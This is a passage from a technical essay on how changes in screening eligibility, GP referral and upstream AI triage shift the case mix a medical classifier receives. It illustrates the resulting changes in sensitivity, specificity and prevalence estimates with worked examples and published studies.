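Both classes become younger and include lighter smokers. For a model that receives age and smoking history, this part of the change resembles covariate shift, except that the model's screening data include no one aged 50 to 54. A model that reads only the scan does not receive age or smoking history directly.

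Some people with cancer will now have a scan years before symptoms would have brought them to a clinic. Butler and colleagues, who use a wider lung screening policy to illustrate their causal diagrams, expect cancers to be found at earlier stages and average weight loss to change. A model that had learned to treat weight loss as a sign of cancer would then miss more cases. Younger people without cancer probably have fewer lung scars and less emphysema, so false alarms should become rarer, as they were among younger people in Uganda.

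Newly eligible people are also having their first scan. In its third yearly round, the programme described earlier has 20 cancers and a sensitivity of 60%. If it adds 10,000 newly eligible people in whom both kinds of tumour are half as common, they bring 25 more cancers, 15 of which have been visible for over a year. Sensitivity across the whole programme rises to 70%, because the classifier more easily finds tumours that have been visible for longer, then returns to 60% a year later. A deployer who measured sensitivity only in the year of the change might credit the new criteria with a lasting improvement.

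The numbers in this count are invented, and the lung and tuberculosis studies above cannot supply real ones. Those studies compare different groups of people, and none follows one deployed model through a change in eligibility.

### A programme that only grows

A screening programme can expand in a way that changes the prevalence of cancer but not what cases with or without cancer look like, which is called label shift. Suppose a health service extends its lung screening invitation to a second district, where the same kinds of people accept. Slow-growing and fast-growing tumours are both twice as common there but grow at the same speeds as in the first district. Among 10,000 people in the first round, 80 have slow tumours and 20 have fast ones, compared with 40 and 10 in the first district. Prevalence is therefore 1% instead of 0.5%, but sensitivity stays at 78%. If benign nodules are also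 alike in the two districts, the false-positive rate doesn't change either. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the classifier flags 5.73% of people in the second district, and the confusion-matrix estimate of prevalence is correct at 1%.

In the German trial, González Maldonado and colleagues tested a simple version of the Brock model, which was built on first-round scans in Canada. At a 2% risk threshold, its sensitivity was 81% in Germany and 85% in Canada, and its specificity was 90% in both. It predicted that 1.2% of the German nodules were malignant, and 1.1% were. The German sensitivity is imprecise because there were only 32 malignant nodules. The agreement between the two trials is not surprising, since both recruited by smoking history and the model received first-round nodules each time.

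The deployer has to compare districts at the same screening round. The second district is in its first round while the first may be in its third, so pooling them changes the positive cases even if invitation and uptake are identical. The prevalence estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If that rate were 5.5% in the second district instead of the assumed 5%, the formula would give a prevalence of 1.7% when the true figure was 1%.

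## Changes in referral criteria and in who refers

A screening programme invites people by age or risk, before anyone has examined them. A doctor who refers a patient to hospital has heard about her symptoms, probably examined her and perhaps seen a blood test. The doctor therefore selects patients using evidence that is often the same as, or closely related to, some of what the hospital's classifier receives. Doctors refer the patients who look ill. This changes the mix of sick patients only moderately, because many of them look ill anyway, but the healthy patients who are referred are those who happen to resemble the sick. Usher-Smith and colleagues call this the *referral filter* and expect a test to have higher sensitivity and lower specificity among the patients who pass it.

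### Stricter and looser referral

Suppose 1,000 patients see their general practitioners (GPs) about symptoms that could come from a certain disease, and 100 of them have it. The GPs rate their suspicion of disease as high, medium or low. A hospital classifier would flag the patients at these rates:

| GP's suspicion | Sick patients | Healthy patients | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged |
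|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 45 | 90% | 50% |
| Medium | 30 | 225 | 70% | 25% |
| Low | 20 | 630 | 40% | 5% |

The classifier's error rates at the hospital depend on which of these groups the GPs refer.

| Patients referred | Sensitivity | Specificity | Prevalence among the referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 88% | 10% |
| High and medium | 83% | 71% | 23% |
| High only | 90% | 50% | 53% |
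| Medium only | 70% | 75% | 12% |

When GPs refer only the most suspicious cases instead of everyone, sensitivity rises from 74% to 90% and specificity falls from 88% to 50%. Specificity changes more because 70% of healthy patients are in the low group, compared with 20% of sick patients.

The last row is an exception because the clinic's GPs send the most worrying patients straight to an emergency department. The clinic never receives the sick patients who are easiest to recognise, so the classifier's sensitivity is lower there than it would be in general practice, as is its specificity. The usual pattern holds only if doctors send everyone above some level of suspicion to the same place.

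### The same patients before and after referral

Most studies of referral compare one group of patients in general practice with a different group in hospital. *Test accuracy of faecal calprotectin for inflammatory bowel disease* (Freeman, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2021) instead compares all the patients British GPs tested with those the GPs then referred. Calprotectin is a protein that rises in the stool when the gut is inflamed. A high level may indicate inflammatory bowel disease (IBD), which causes symptoms much like those of the far more common irritable bowel syndrome. The study covered 5,970 adults, and a result above 50 micrograms per gram counted as a flag.

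| | IBD, flagged | IBD, not flagged | No IBD, flagged | No IBD, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 195 | 15 | 2,219 | 3,541 |
| Referred within six weeks | 138 | 11 | 1,330 | 1,599 |
| Share referred | 71% | 73% | 60% | 45% |

Sensitivity was 92.9% among everyone tested and 92.6% among those referred, but specificity was lower among those referred, at 54.6% compared with 61.5%. Two-thirds of the 2,892 patients whom the GPs did not refer were true negatives, so many of the patients whom the test classified correctly did not reach the hospital.

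The selection formula shows exactly where the change comes from. Within each class,

$$\text{odds of a flag after referral} = \text{odds of a flag before} \times \frac{\text{share of flagged patients referred}}{\text{share of unflagged patients referred}}.$$

For patients without IBD, the fraction is 60/45, or about 1.3, so false positives become more common. For patients with IBD, it is close to 1, so sensitivity barely changes. But this fraction depends on only 15 unflagged patients, so the stable sensitivity may be partly luck.

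A seven-point fall in specificity sounds harmless, but prevalence was low and that made the prevalence estimate very sensitive to it. The flag rate among referred patients was 47.7%. With the error rates for everyone tested, the confusion-matrix estimate is

$$\frac{0.477 - 0.385}{0.929 - 0.385} = 17\%,$$

while the true prevalence among the referred was 4.8%. The GPs' selection was quite mild, too. They referred just over half of the patients, including 45% of those with a negative test.

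The study's main weakness is that it defined disease as a recorded diagnosis or an IBD drug within six months of the test. Patients whose GPs did not refer them were less likely to be diagnosed, so some of the unreferred "negatives" may have had IBD. Freeman and colleagues also had to exclude nearly half the tests because the records contained no numerical result.

### Pulmonary embolism in four settings

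*Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* (Geersing, Takada and colleagues, 2022) pooled the individual records of 35,248 patients from 23 studies. A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Doctors decide who can safely go without a scan by combining a few clinical signs with the level of D-dimer, a substance in the blood that rises when clots break down. Here, a patient is flagged if such a strategy does not rule out an embolism.

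Specificity ranged from 7.9% to 67.4%, while sensitivity stayed above 93%. The lowest and highest specificities come from different strategies as well as different settings, so the range exaggerates the effect of referral. It is fairer to compare settings within one strategy. The Wells rule is a points score, and YEARS is a simplified version of it.

| Specificity of | General practice | Referred patients | Hospital inpatients and nursing homes |
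|---|---|---|---|
| YEARS | 61% | 54% | 36% |
| Wells rule, fixed D-dimer limit | 41% | 35% | 20% |
| Wells rule, D-dimer limit adjusted to the patient's risk | 67% | 61% | 40% |

The values in every row fall from left to right, but the drop from general practice to referred patients is small compared with the uncertainty. For YEARS, the 95% interval is 48–72% in general practice and 50–59% among referred patients. The interval for inpatients is clearly lower, at 31–41%, but these patients were already in hospital with another serious illness, rather than referred by a GP who suspected embolism.

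The records also show how each class changed.

| | Self-referred to emergency care | General practice | Referred | Inpatients and nursing homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median D-dimer without embolism (ng/ml) | 328 | 440 | 606 | 1,000 |
| Median D-dimer with embolism (ng/ml) | 2,234 | 3,260 | 2,750 | 3,195 |
| No embolism, but doctor thought it the likeliest diagnosis | 21% | 29% | 46% | 45% |

Among patients without an embolism, D-dimer tripled across the settings. Among patients with one, it was lowest in the self-referred group but showed no steady trend across the other settings. Laboratories used different D-dimer tests, which may account for some of the variation. The last row shows the effect of referral most directly. Many referred patients had no embolism, but a doctor had thought they did, and the doctor's opinion is itself an item in the Wells rule.

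Sensitivity had little room to change, since doctors designed these strategies to miss almost nobody. It could change more for a classifier with a sensitivity of 75%.

### When the usual direction reverses

Large collections of studies mostly support the referral filter. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point rise in prevalence. About a third of the meta-analyses showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. According to *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025), a later study of more than 500 meta-analyses associated higher prevalence with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. The paper notes that most of this evidence comes from hospitals,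 so it offers little information about the step from general practice to hospital.

Vijfschagt and colleagues compared the accuracy of 13 tests in referred and non-referred patients, using 156 studies in all and at least three per test in each group. None of the 13 showed the expected pattern of lower sensitivity and higher specificity before referral. Seven showed the reverse, and in the other six, sensitivity and specificity were either both higher or both lower before referral.

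This seriously challenges the textbook account, though less decisively than the count suggests. Seven of the tests were signs or symptoms, such as a change in bowel habit for colorectal cancer, and for six of those seven the confidence intervals of the two settings overlapped. The studies also came from different places and used different patients. For calprotectin at 50 micrograms per gram, the pooled specificity was 19 points lower before referral, whereas Freeman and colleagues found it seven points higher. Freeman and colleagues used the same patients and test results on both sides of the comparison, so theirs is the better evidence about the filter itself. The pooled results reflect the filter together with every other difference between general practice and hospital.

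Some of those other differences concern the person doing the test. Vijfschagt and colleagues suggest that GPs may count doubtful signs of melanoma or colorectal cancer as positive because missing a cancer is so serious, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Inexperience could explain why ultrasound for sinusitis had lower sensitivity and specificity before referral. Other differences concern the patients. Doctors may refer a high share of borderline moles, and they treat most influenza and streptococcal throat infections without referral. Both infections were more common in non-referred patients, so prevalence is not always higher in hospital.

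Patients may also differ between settings that are both labelled "primary care". *Comparing outcomes from tailored meta-analysis* compares 14 published calprotectin studies with routine British GP records. None of the studies, including the three from primary care, had a sensitivity and specificity within the range that was plausible given the records. Pooling the nine studies that seemed most applicable according to one method gave a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 68%. These were further from the 93% and 61% in the records than the estimates from a simple pool of all 14 studies.

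Measured accuracy also varies with how researchers recruit patients. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* covers 487 studies and uses the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a flag among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. The ratio was half as large in studies that recruited patients referred for the test as in studies that recruited them by symptoms. This is consistent with referral filtering patients so that the sick and the healthy look more alike. The ratio was almost five times as large in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls as in other designs, but that estimate was very imprecise.

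Usher-Smith and colleagues show how the last kind of study can affect a GP's decisions. In their invented example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when ear, nose and throat patients are compared with orthopaedic patients, but 72% and 92% in the general population. If 10% of a GP's patients have a bacterial infection, 78% of positive results would be correct according to the first pair of figures and 50% according to the second. Both calculations already use the GP's own prevalence, so correcting for prevalence does not remove the discrepancy.

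### From tests to learned classifiers

Almost all of this evidence concerns single measurements and simple scores. The selection formula also applies to a neural network, since it requires only that the program flags some patients and not others. Differences in readers' skill matter less, because software processes an X-ray the same way at every site, but they still matter if a person supplies the inputs, such as a description of a mole.

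Unlike a fixed blood test, a classifier trained on referred patients learns what separates the sick from the healthy among the people referred. A classifier trained on the people tested in New Zealand's first wave of COVID-19, for example, would have learned to ignore a cough, because coughs were about equally common in people with and without the disease. If doctors then stopped requiring symptoms for a test, a cough would become informative again, but the classifier would still ignore it. A classifier can also learn to infer a doctor's suspicion from its inputs, as may have happened in the Austrian hospital where the choice of blood tests was an input.

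One model provides a modest counterexample to the usual direction. *Development and external validation of a faecal immunochemical test-based prediction model* evaluates COLONPREDICT, which predicts colorectal cancer in patients with symptoms. The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) measures blood in the stool. Among patients referred for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, the AUC was 0.91 for referrals from primary care and 0.93 for referrals from secondary care. At one threshold, sensitivity was 89% in both groups, while specificity was 76% for primary-care referrals and 80% for secondary-care referrals. Doctors had already chosen to request a colonoscopy for the patients in both groups, so the results compare two referral routes and do not show how the model would perform in patients whom nobody had referred.

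### A new test before referral

In England, GPs use the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which detects blood in the stool, to help decide which patients with bowel symptoms to refer for colonoscopy. Adding such a test changes which patients reach the hospital, even if symptoms, cancers and GPs stay the same. Patients without cancer now arrive because they have blood in the stool from some other cause, such as haemorrhoids. If the classifier uses signs of blood loss, such as anaemia, these patients will probably resemble cancer patients more than earlier referrals without cancer did. Patients whose cancers were not bleeding at the time of the test are no longer referred.

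A classifier that already uses the FIT result loses much of its advantage when GPs start selecting patients by that result. Before the change, a low result helped it identify healthy patients, but afterwards nearly everyone it receives has a high result. If GPs selected on the result alone, the change would be a covariate shift, but the AUC would probably still fall because the most useful input would vary much less.

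In the calprotectin data, the extreme case would be GPs referring every patient with a positive result and no others. The hospital would then have received 2,414 patients, 195 of them with IBD. Because all of them would have tested positive, calprotectin would have had a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of zero and no diagnostic value at that threshold in this group, even though the test itself had not changed.

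Freeman and colleagues note that the national recommendation for calprotectin assumed that referral would depend on the test result, but GPs referred 1,610 of the 3,556 patients with a negative result and did not refer 946 of the 2,414 with a positive one. *Faecal calprotectin to detect inflammatory bowel disease* adds that patients reached the hospital by several routes, including cancer pathways. A deployer who took the written guidance as the selection rule would therefore have predicted far too large a change in the cases referred. She would also have missed a later change if GPs gradually began to follow the guidance more closely, because the guidance itself would have stayed the same.

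A required test usually comes with a threshold, and changing the threshold also changes the referral rule. Raising one such threshold from 50 to 100 micrograms per gram would have removed 875 false positives and missed 14 more patients with IBD. Thresholds also complicate comparisons between settings. *Natriuretic peptide testing and heart failure diagnosis in primary care* reports that a blood test for heart failure was less sensitive at Britain's referral thresholds than a review had found in acute care. One explanation is that patients in acute care have more severe symptoms, but the review also used a lower threshold for one version of the test, which would raise sensitivity in any setting.

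### New routes to the hospital

Patients who refer themselves have been filtered by their own worry but not by anyone with medical training. In the embolism studies, one checklist, used together with a low Wells score, had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 22% among self-referred emergency patients, compared with 98% and 12% among referred patients. Both differences are in the usual direction. Of the patients whom the checklist ruled out, 1.1% of the self-referred group had an embolism, compared with 6.0% of the referred group. Most of that increase probably reflects prevalence, which was 7% among self-referred patients and 20% among referred ones.

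If a hospital that had always relied on GP referrals opened a self-referral route, its classifier would receive a mixture of cases from both routes. The classifier's error rates would depend on the share of patients using each route, which could change from week to week.

A celebrity's diagnosis can produce a sudden change of this kind. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* mentions the possibility but gives no data, so the figures here are illustrative. After the news, the clinic that normally receives the 350 patients of high and medium suspicion also receives 350 people typical of the low group. Sensitivity falls from 83% to 77%, specificity rises from 71% to 84%, and prevalence at the clinic falls from 23% to 13%. The flag rate is now 24%, below the old false-positive rate of 29%, so the confusion-matrix estimate of prevalence is −10%, an impossible value that the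 deployer would notice. With only 100 extra people, the estimate would be about 8%, which would look plausible even though the true prevalence was 18%.

Such a surge may last only a few weeks. A deployer who measured new error rates at its peak and kept using them would have the opposite problem once the extra visitors stopped coming.

### A change in who is admitted

A program that monitors inpatients receives different cases when the hospital admits different patients. In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. This was a real failure of this kind, but its cause is less clear than short accounts suggest. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* attributes the spurious alerts to changes in patients' demographic characteristics. The chair of the hospital's AI committee co-wrote the paper,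 so the account is close to first-hand, but it gives no error rates from before or after the change and no breakdown of the patients.

The pandemic brought a new disease as well as a new mix of patients. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, studied 431,017 admissions to five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Sepsis caused by the coronavirus occurred in 28.2% of admissions with a positive test for the virus and 1.5% of all admissions, compared with 7.1% of all admissions for presumed bacterial sepsis. An alert for a patient with viral sepsis is correct if the program should detect sepsis of any kind, but it is a false positive if the program should detect only bacterial sepsis, even though the patient looks very much like a bacterial case.

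A change in admissions could have raised the false-positive rate even without the virus. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 inpatients without sepsis. Of these, 600 are in for planned operations, and 5% of them trigger an alert. The other 400 are more seriously ill, and 20% of them trigger one. The false-positive rate is 11%. If the hospital postpones four-fifths of the operations, the rate rises to 17%, because most of the patients least likely to trigger a false alert are no longer there.

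Losing healthy-looking patients would raise the false-positive rate but reduce the number of false alerts, here from 110 to 86. If the Michigan staff were receiving more false alerts in total, patients with fever from COVID-19 are a more likely cause than missing surgical patients. Both changes could have happened at once, and separating their effects would require alert counts for each type of patient.

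### A new consultation policy in Thailand

*Predicting Retinopathy of Prematurity in Thailand* (Lawanaskol, Patumanond and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for an eye disease of premature babies that can cause blindness. The model estimates the chance that an eye doctor will find the disease at a baby's first planned examination. The data covered 681 babies, 50 of whom had the disease. Most of the babies (637) came from a hospital in Chiang Rai between 2011 and 2015. The AUC was 0.88 after correction for overfitting.

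The policy for consulting eye doctors changed after the Chiang Rai data were complete. Lawanaskol and colleagues think the cohort probably influenced when doctors there asked for an examination. A study can thus help change the selection rule behind its data before anyone uses the resulting model.

Lawanaskol and colleagues did not measure the effect on accuracy or say whether the doctors became more or less willing to refer. A second hospital, in Lampang, supplied data on 44 babies from 2021 and 2022. The model's AUC there was 0.90, but with so few babies the interval runs from 0.80 to almost 1, and those babies were part of the data used to build the model. The researchers rightly do not treat the result as evidence that the model is stable over time.

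Babies with the disease weighed 1,025 grams at birth on average, and the others 1,517 grams. If doctors began to refer heavier and more mature babies, most of the added babies would be healthy and easy to recognise, so specificity would rise. Stricter referral would leave mainly small, very premature babies in both classes. Since birth weight and gestational age are inputs to the model, this part of the change would be close to covariate shift.

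Changes in the timing of referral are harder to deal with. Doctors requested the examination once they considered a baby stable, and the model's inputs include the number of days of oxygen up to that point. If doctors requested it a week earlier, a baby still receiving oxygen would have seven fewer days recorded, which alone would lower the predicted odds of disease by about 17%, based on the model's coefficient for oxygen. The disease would also have had a week less to develop, so some babies who would have counted as positive might now count as negative. A change in referral can therefore alter the inputs and recorded class of the same patients, as well as which patients arrive.

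## Triage by an upstream model

Some hospitals and screening programmes now use software for part of the referral process. This *upstream model* scores every case and sends those above a threshold to a *downstream classifier* or a human reader. A threshold is a more exact selection rule than a GP's suspicion, so its effects should be easier to calculate. It is also easier to change, because a software update can alter it overnight while the referral policy stays the same.

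### When filtering changes only prevalence

Suppose the upstream and downstream scores are independent among positives. For the downstream classifier, keeping only the positives with high upstream scores is then the same as keeping some positives at random. If the scores are also independent among negatives, the result is label shift, and the old sensitivity and specificity still hold.

The independence has to hold within each class. Across all cases, two useful scores will nearly always be correlated because both tend to be higher in sick people, and this correlation does no harm. Problems arise when healthy people who get a high score from one model also tend to get a high score from the other, or when both models tend to give low scores to the same sick people.

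For an example with numbers, let both scores follow a bell curve with variance 1 in each class, with mean 0 in negatives and 1.5 in positives. Within each class their correlation is $\rho = 0.6$, and only cases with an upstream score above 1 pass. Write $U$ for the upstream score, $D$ for the downstream score and $\mu$ for their shared mean in a class. For bell curves, correlation means that

$$D = \mu + \rho\,(U - \mu) + \text{noise},$$

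where the noise is unrelated to $U$. So if filtering raises the average upstream score in a class by some amount, it raises the average downstream score by $\rho$ times that amount.

| | Negatives | Positives |
|---|---|---|
| Share that pass | 16% | 69% |
| Mean upstream score, all cases | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mean upstream score, cases that pass | 1.53 | 2.01 |
| Mean downstream score, cases that pass | 0.92 | 1.81 |

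Filtering raises the negatives' average score much more than the positives', because a negative has to be quite unusual to pass and a positive doesn't. The gap between the downstream means therefore falls from 1.5 to 0.89. The variance within each class also shrinks a little, to 0.71 and 0.82. If we treat the filtered scores as normally distributed, which is only roughly right, the AUC is the standard normal cumulative probability at the gap divided by the square root of the summed variances, and it falls from 0.86 to 0.76.

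With a correlation of 0, the same 16% and 69% pass, but the downstream means stay at 0 and 1.5 and the AUC stays at 0.86.

If the downstream classifier flags every score above 1, its sensitivity is 69% and its false-positive rate is 16% when it receives everyone. When it receives only the cases that pass the upstream model, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.6, these rates rise to 81% and 46%. If 5% of the population is positive, 19% of the cases that pass are positive, whatever the correlation. A deployer who estimates that share with the confusion-matrix method, using the rates measured before filtering, gets the correct 19% if the scores are independent, but 69% if their correlation is 0.6.

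The two classes needn't have the same correlation, and it matters a lot which one has it.

| Correlation in negatives | Correlation in positives | Gap after filtering | AUC after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.81 | 0.91 |

In the last row, the downstream classifier performs better on the filtered cases than on all cases, because the positives that pass the filter are the obvious ones, while the negatives are still typical.

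### How strongly real scores are correlated

Analysts often assume independence because they have data on each test separately but not on the two together. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, which models pairs of COVID-19 tests, assumes it in the main analysis and relaxes it in a supplement. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which it fails badly, using data from patients in Oxford who took the faecal immunochemical test twice. Of the 1,299 patients without colorectal cancer, 9% were positive on the second test. Among the 129 whose first test had been positive, 49% were positive again, compared with 4% of the rest. This is an extreme case, because the upstream and downstream tests are the same and a person who bleeds for a harmless reason may well keep bleeding. The data include only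 ten cancers, too few to give a useful figure for patients with cancer.

Mammography with an AI model upstream and a radiologist downstream is at the other end. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, compared a publicly available model's scores with radiologists' assessments of 119 mammography images with cancer and 271 without. The correlation was 0.40 for images with cancer and 0.09 for those without. At one threshold, the model would have passed on 72% of the images with cancer and 30% of the rest. The radiologists' sensitivity works out at 86% on the images passed on, compared with 76% on all images, and their specificity at 78%, compared with 77%. This resembles the last row of the table above. The radiologists assessed the images without any filter, so the figures show how filtering changes the mix of cases but not how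 it might change the way radiologists read.

*A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Doshi and Shah, 2026) illustrates triage with two models in sequence. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. A small model that could run in a clinic screens photographs of the eye for disease serious enough to refer. The photographs it flags go to a much larger model in the cloud, which grades the severity and, in one version of the design, can overrule the referral. The test set had 733 photographs, 298 of them with referable disease. The small model forwarded 363, of which 295 were referable and 68 were not.

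| Large model receives | Sensitivity | Specificity | Prevalence among cases received |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 733 photographs | 96% | 92% | 41% |
| The 363 forwarded | 96% | 50% | 81% |

The second row comes from subtracting the small model's results from those of the pair. On all the photographs, the large model made 35 false referrals. Of these, 34 were among the 68 negatives that the small model had wrongly forwarded, and one was among the other 367 negatives. This is probably because "not referable" includes mild retinopathy, which looks most like the cases just above the referral threshold, and both models tend to misclassify it.

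It is plausible that programs share more mistakes with each other than with people, but two datasets are too few to conclude this. Two programs may process the same pixels and may have been trained on the same public images. A hospital that buys both models from one vendor should probably expect their errors to be highly correlated until someone has measured the correlation.

If the upstream model uses only inputs that the downstream classifier also receives, the filtering is a covariate shift, and the true probability of disease for a given photograph does not change. The probability of disease *for a given downstream score* can still change, because the upstream model may use information in the photograph that the score leaves out.

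One remedy is to pass on the upstream model's uncertainty with each case. *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a two-stage system in which the first stage predicts whether a patient's medication needs to change and the second predicts the dose. The second stage gives a wider range of doses when the first stage's prediction is less certain.

### Which designs change the downstream cases

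"Triage" covers arrangements with very different effects. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) categorise those in use or under study for mammography. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so triage could save a good deal of reading.

| Upstream model's job | Cases that reach the next reader or classifier |
|---|---|
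| Clear the lowest scores | Those above the threshold |
| Clear the lowest scores and recall the highest | Those in the middle |
| Decide alone when confident | Those it is unsure about |
| Reorder the worklist | All of them, in a new order |
| Assign one reader or two | All of them for the first reader, high scores for the second |

Automatic recall of the highest-scoring cases removes the positives that are easiest to recognise from the downstream classifier's input. GPs had the same effect when they sent their most worrying patients straight to an emergency department. In the two-score example, if cases with an upstream score above 2.5 also skip the downstream classifier, the gap between its class means falls further, from 0.89 to 0.74.

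Selecting cases by confidence has a similar effect. A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tested a design in which a program makes the recall decision alone when it is confident and two radiologists read the rest, about 62% of the mammograms. Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that the program's AUC was 0.96 on the mammograms it was certain about and 0.87 on the others. Radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain mammograms, so their error rate across all mammograms would understate their error rate on the ones they still read.

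Triage that only reorders a worklist does not change which cases the downstream classifier receives, provided that someone finishes the list. If a clinic reads the suspicious mammograms in the morning and a deployer calculates error rates at noon, the rates describe only the suspicious cases. People may also read differently once they know the order. AuntMinnie quotes the radiologist Connie Lehman, who asks whether it is safe if radiologists come to "barely look at the low-risk cases". A downstream program, by contrast, would process each case the same way regardless of its place in the list.

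The largest test of using an upstream model to assign readers is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly allocated about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to Sossavi and colleagues, one radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The model also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading, which is about what one would expect if nine in ten women had one reading instead of two.

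In the MASAI trial, only the cases in the top tier of risk went to a second reader, though nobody was removed from screening. If a health service later used a classifier for the second reading, the classifier would receive only those cases, and error rates from ordinary double reading would not apply to it.

Some systems use a model to choose among several specialist classifiers. In *One VLM, Two Roles* (2025), a model that handles both images and text processes a medical image in three stages and picks a specialist, or stops early if it finds no match. Each specialist therefore receives cases through its own selection rule. In one of the paper's examples, the model's second guess about the abnormality leads to the wrong specialist, whereas its first guess would have ended the process without choosing one. A small change in one cut-off can thus move cases between specialists or out of the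 system altogether.

### A new threshold or a new version

If a clinic's written policy sends "AI-positive mammograms" to a radiologist, raising the AI model's threshold can reduce the number sent without changing the policy's wording. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the threshold using 114,229 screening mammograms that radiologists in San Francisco had already read in the ordinary way. They scored the mammograms with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year. They then counted what would have happened at each threshold if the clinic had not sent mammograms scoring below it to a radiologist.

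| Mirai threshold | Mammograms left to read | Cancer among them | Radiologists' sensitivity | Radiologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114,229 | 0.8% | 83% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 73,102 | 1.1% | 84% | 91% |
| 0.20 | 29,009 | 2.2% | 90% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 6,723 | 5.8% | 96% | 83% |

The radiologists and their decisions are identical in every row. The changes are smaller than in the two-score example, which fits the weak correlation that Mastrianni and colleagues found among women without cancer, but they can still make a prevalence estimate badly wrong. Someone who measured the error rates at a threshold of 0.05, and did not know that the threshold had since moved to 0.20, would estimate that 5.7% of the mammograms showed cancer when the true figure was 2.2%.

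Moving the upstream model's threshold at least changes how many cases arrive, so a deployer who counts them will notice. In *Model Drift Analysis in Real-World Use*, Onieva, Louis and colleagues (2022) tracked the monthly share of examinations that a commercial mammography program flagged as suspicious at 66 American sites. Over a year and 303,222 examinations, that share varied by less than 1.5 percentage points at each of the program's three thresholds. They concluded that there was no significant drift.

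The number of cases an upstream model passes can stay the same while the mix of cases changes. In the earlier two-score example, suppose the correlation between the scores within each class is at first 0.3. The downstream classifier then has a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 29% on the cases that pass, and the deployer measures both correctly. The vendor then releases a new upstream version that still passes 16% of negatives and 69% of positives, but its training data overlap more with the downstream classifier's, and the correlation rises to 0.6. The downstream rates become 81% and 46%. If the deployer keeps using the old rates, its estimate of prevalence among the cases that pass rises from 19% to 51%, although the true figure is still 19%. The vendor could truthfully report that the upstream model's sensitivity, specificity and share of flagged cases had not changed.

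An upstream model's version and threshold are part of the selection rule, so a policy that names only the product leaves out most of that rule. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, one team used version 1.7.0 of the mammography program Transpara to clear mammograms with scores up to 3, another used the same version to clear those with scores below 5, and the MASAI trial used it to assign readers. Two other teams used different versions of Lunit INSIGHT MMG, with thresholds of 53.4 and 30.4.

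The model behind a triage chatbot is especially easy to replace, since an operator can do it with one line of configuration. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) compares large language models on triage in Nigerian primary care, where the choices include treating the patient on the spot and referring immediately. Some models referred too many patients and others too few, and neither model size nor developer predicted which. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored best when the aim was to limit the burden on the health system, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B scored best when the aim was a balance. Even a rule that referred everyone immediately did well when emergencies mattered most. These models are old by now, but a clinic that replaced one Llama model with the other would send the hospital a different mix of patients, and it would not have to record the change in its published policy.

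*IyawoBench v2.0* recommends addressing such failures mainly through the wording of the prompt and the design of the system around the model. This is sensible, but it means that editing the prompt can also change who gets referred. The benchmark measures only the triage step. Whether a hospital's classifier would perform worse depends on the inputs it receives for the patients affected by the swap.

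### The cases nobody diagnoses

When an upstream model clears a case, the search for a diagnosis usually ends. If no radiologist reads the mammogram, nobody recalls the woman and she has no biopsy. Fanshawe and colleagues call the general problem partial verification and note that accuracy figures that ignore it are biased.

The San Francisco data show how large the bias could be. At a threshold of 0.20, Mirai would have cleared 223 of the 864 women with cancer. In ordinary practice, radiologists had recalled 141 of those 223 women but not the other 82, whose cancers were diagnosed within a year. If the clinic had cleared all 223 and the 141 cancers had stayed undiagnosed during that year, its records would contain 723 cancers. Mirai's sensitivity would appear to be 89% instead of 74%. The radiologists would have found 575 cancers, so the sensitivity of the whole pathway would appear to be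 80% instead of 67%.

That is close to the worst case, because some of the 141 would have caused symptoms before the end of the year. How many is hard to guess and depends on how long the programme waits. The MASAI trial followed every woman for two years and counted *interval cancers*, those that appear after a normal screening result and before the next round. Such follow-up recovers many of the missing diagnoses when a disease progresses quickly, but it may not when the disease is slow, and a cancer that appears three years later looks like a new case.

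Statistical methods can partly compensate for the missing diagnoses of cleared cases, but they require an assumption. Some of the methods that Fanshawe and colleagues review assume that the association between the two tests is equally strong in sick and healthy people. The mammography data of Mastrianni and colleagues give little support to that assumption, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.09 in the two groups. Diagnosing a random sample of the cleared cases would avoid the assumption.

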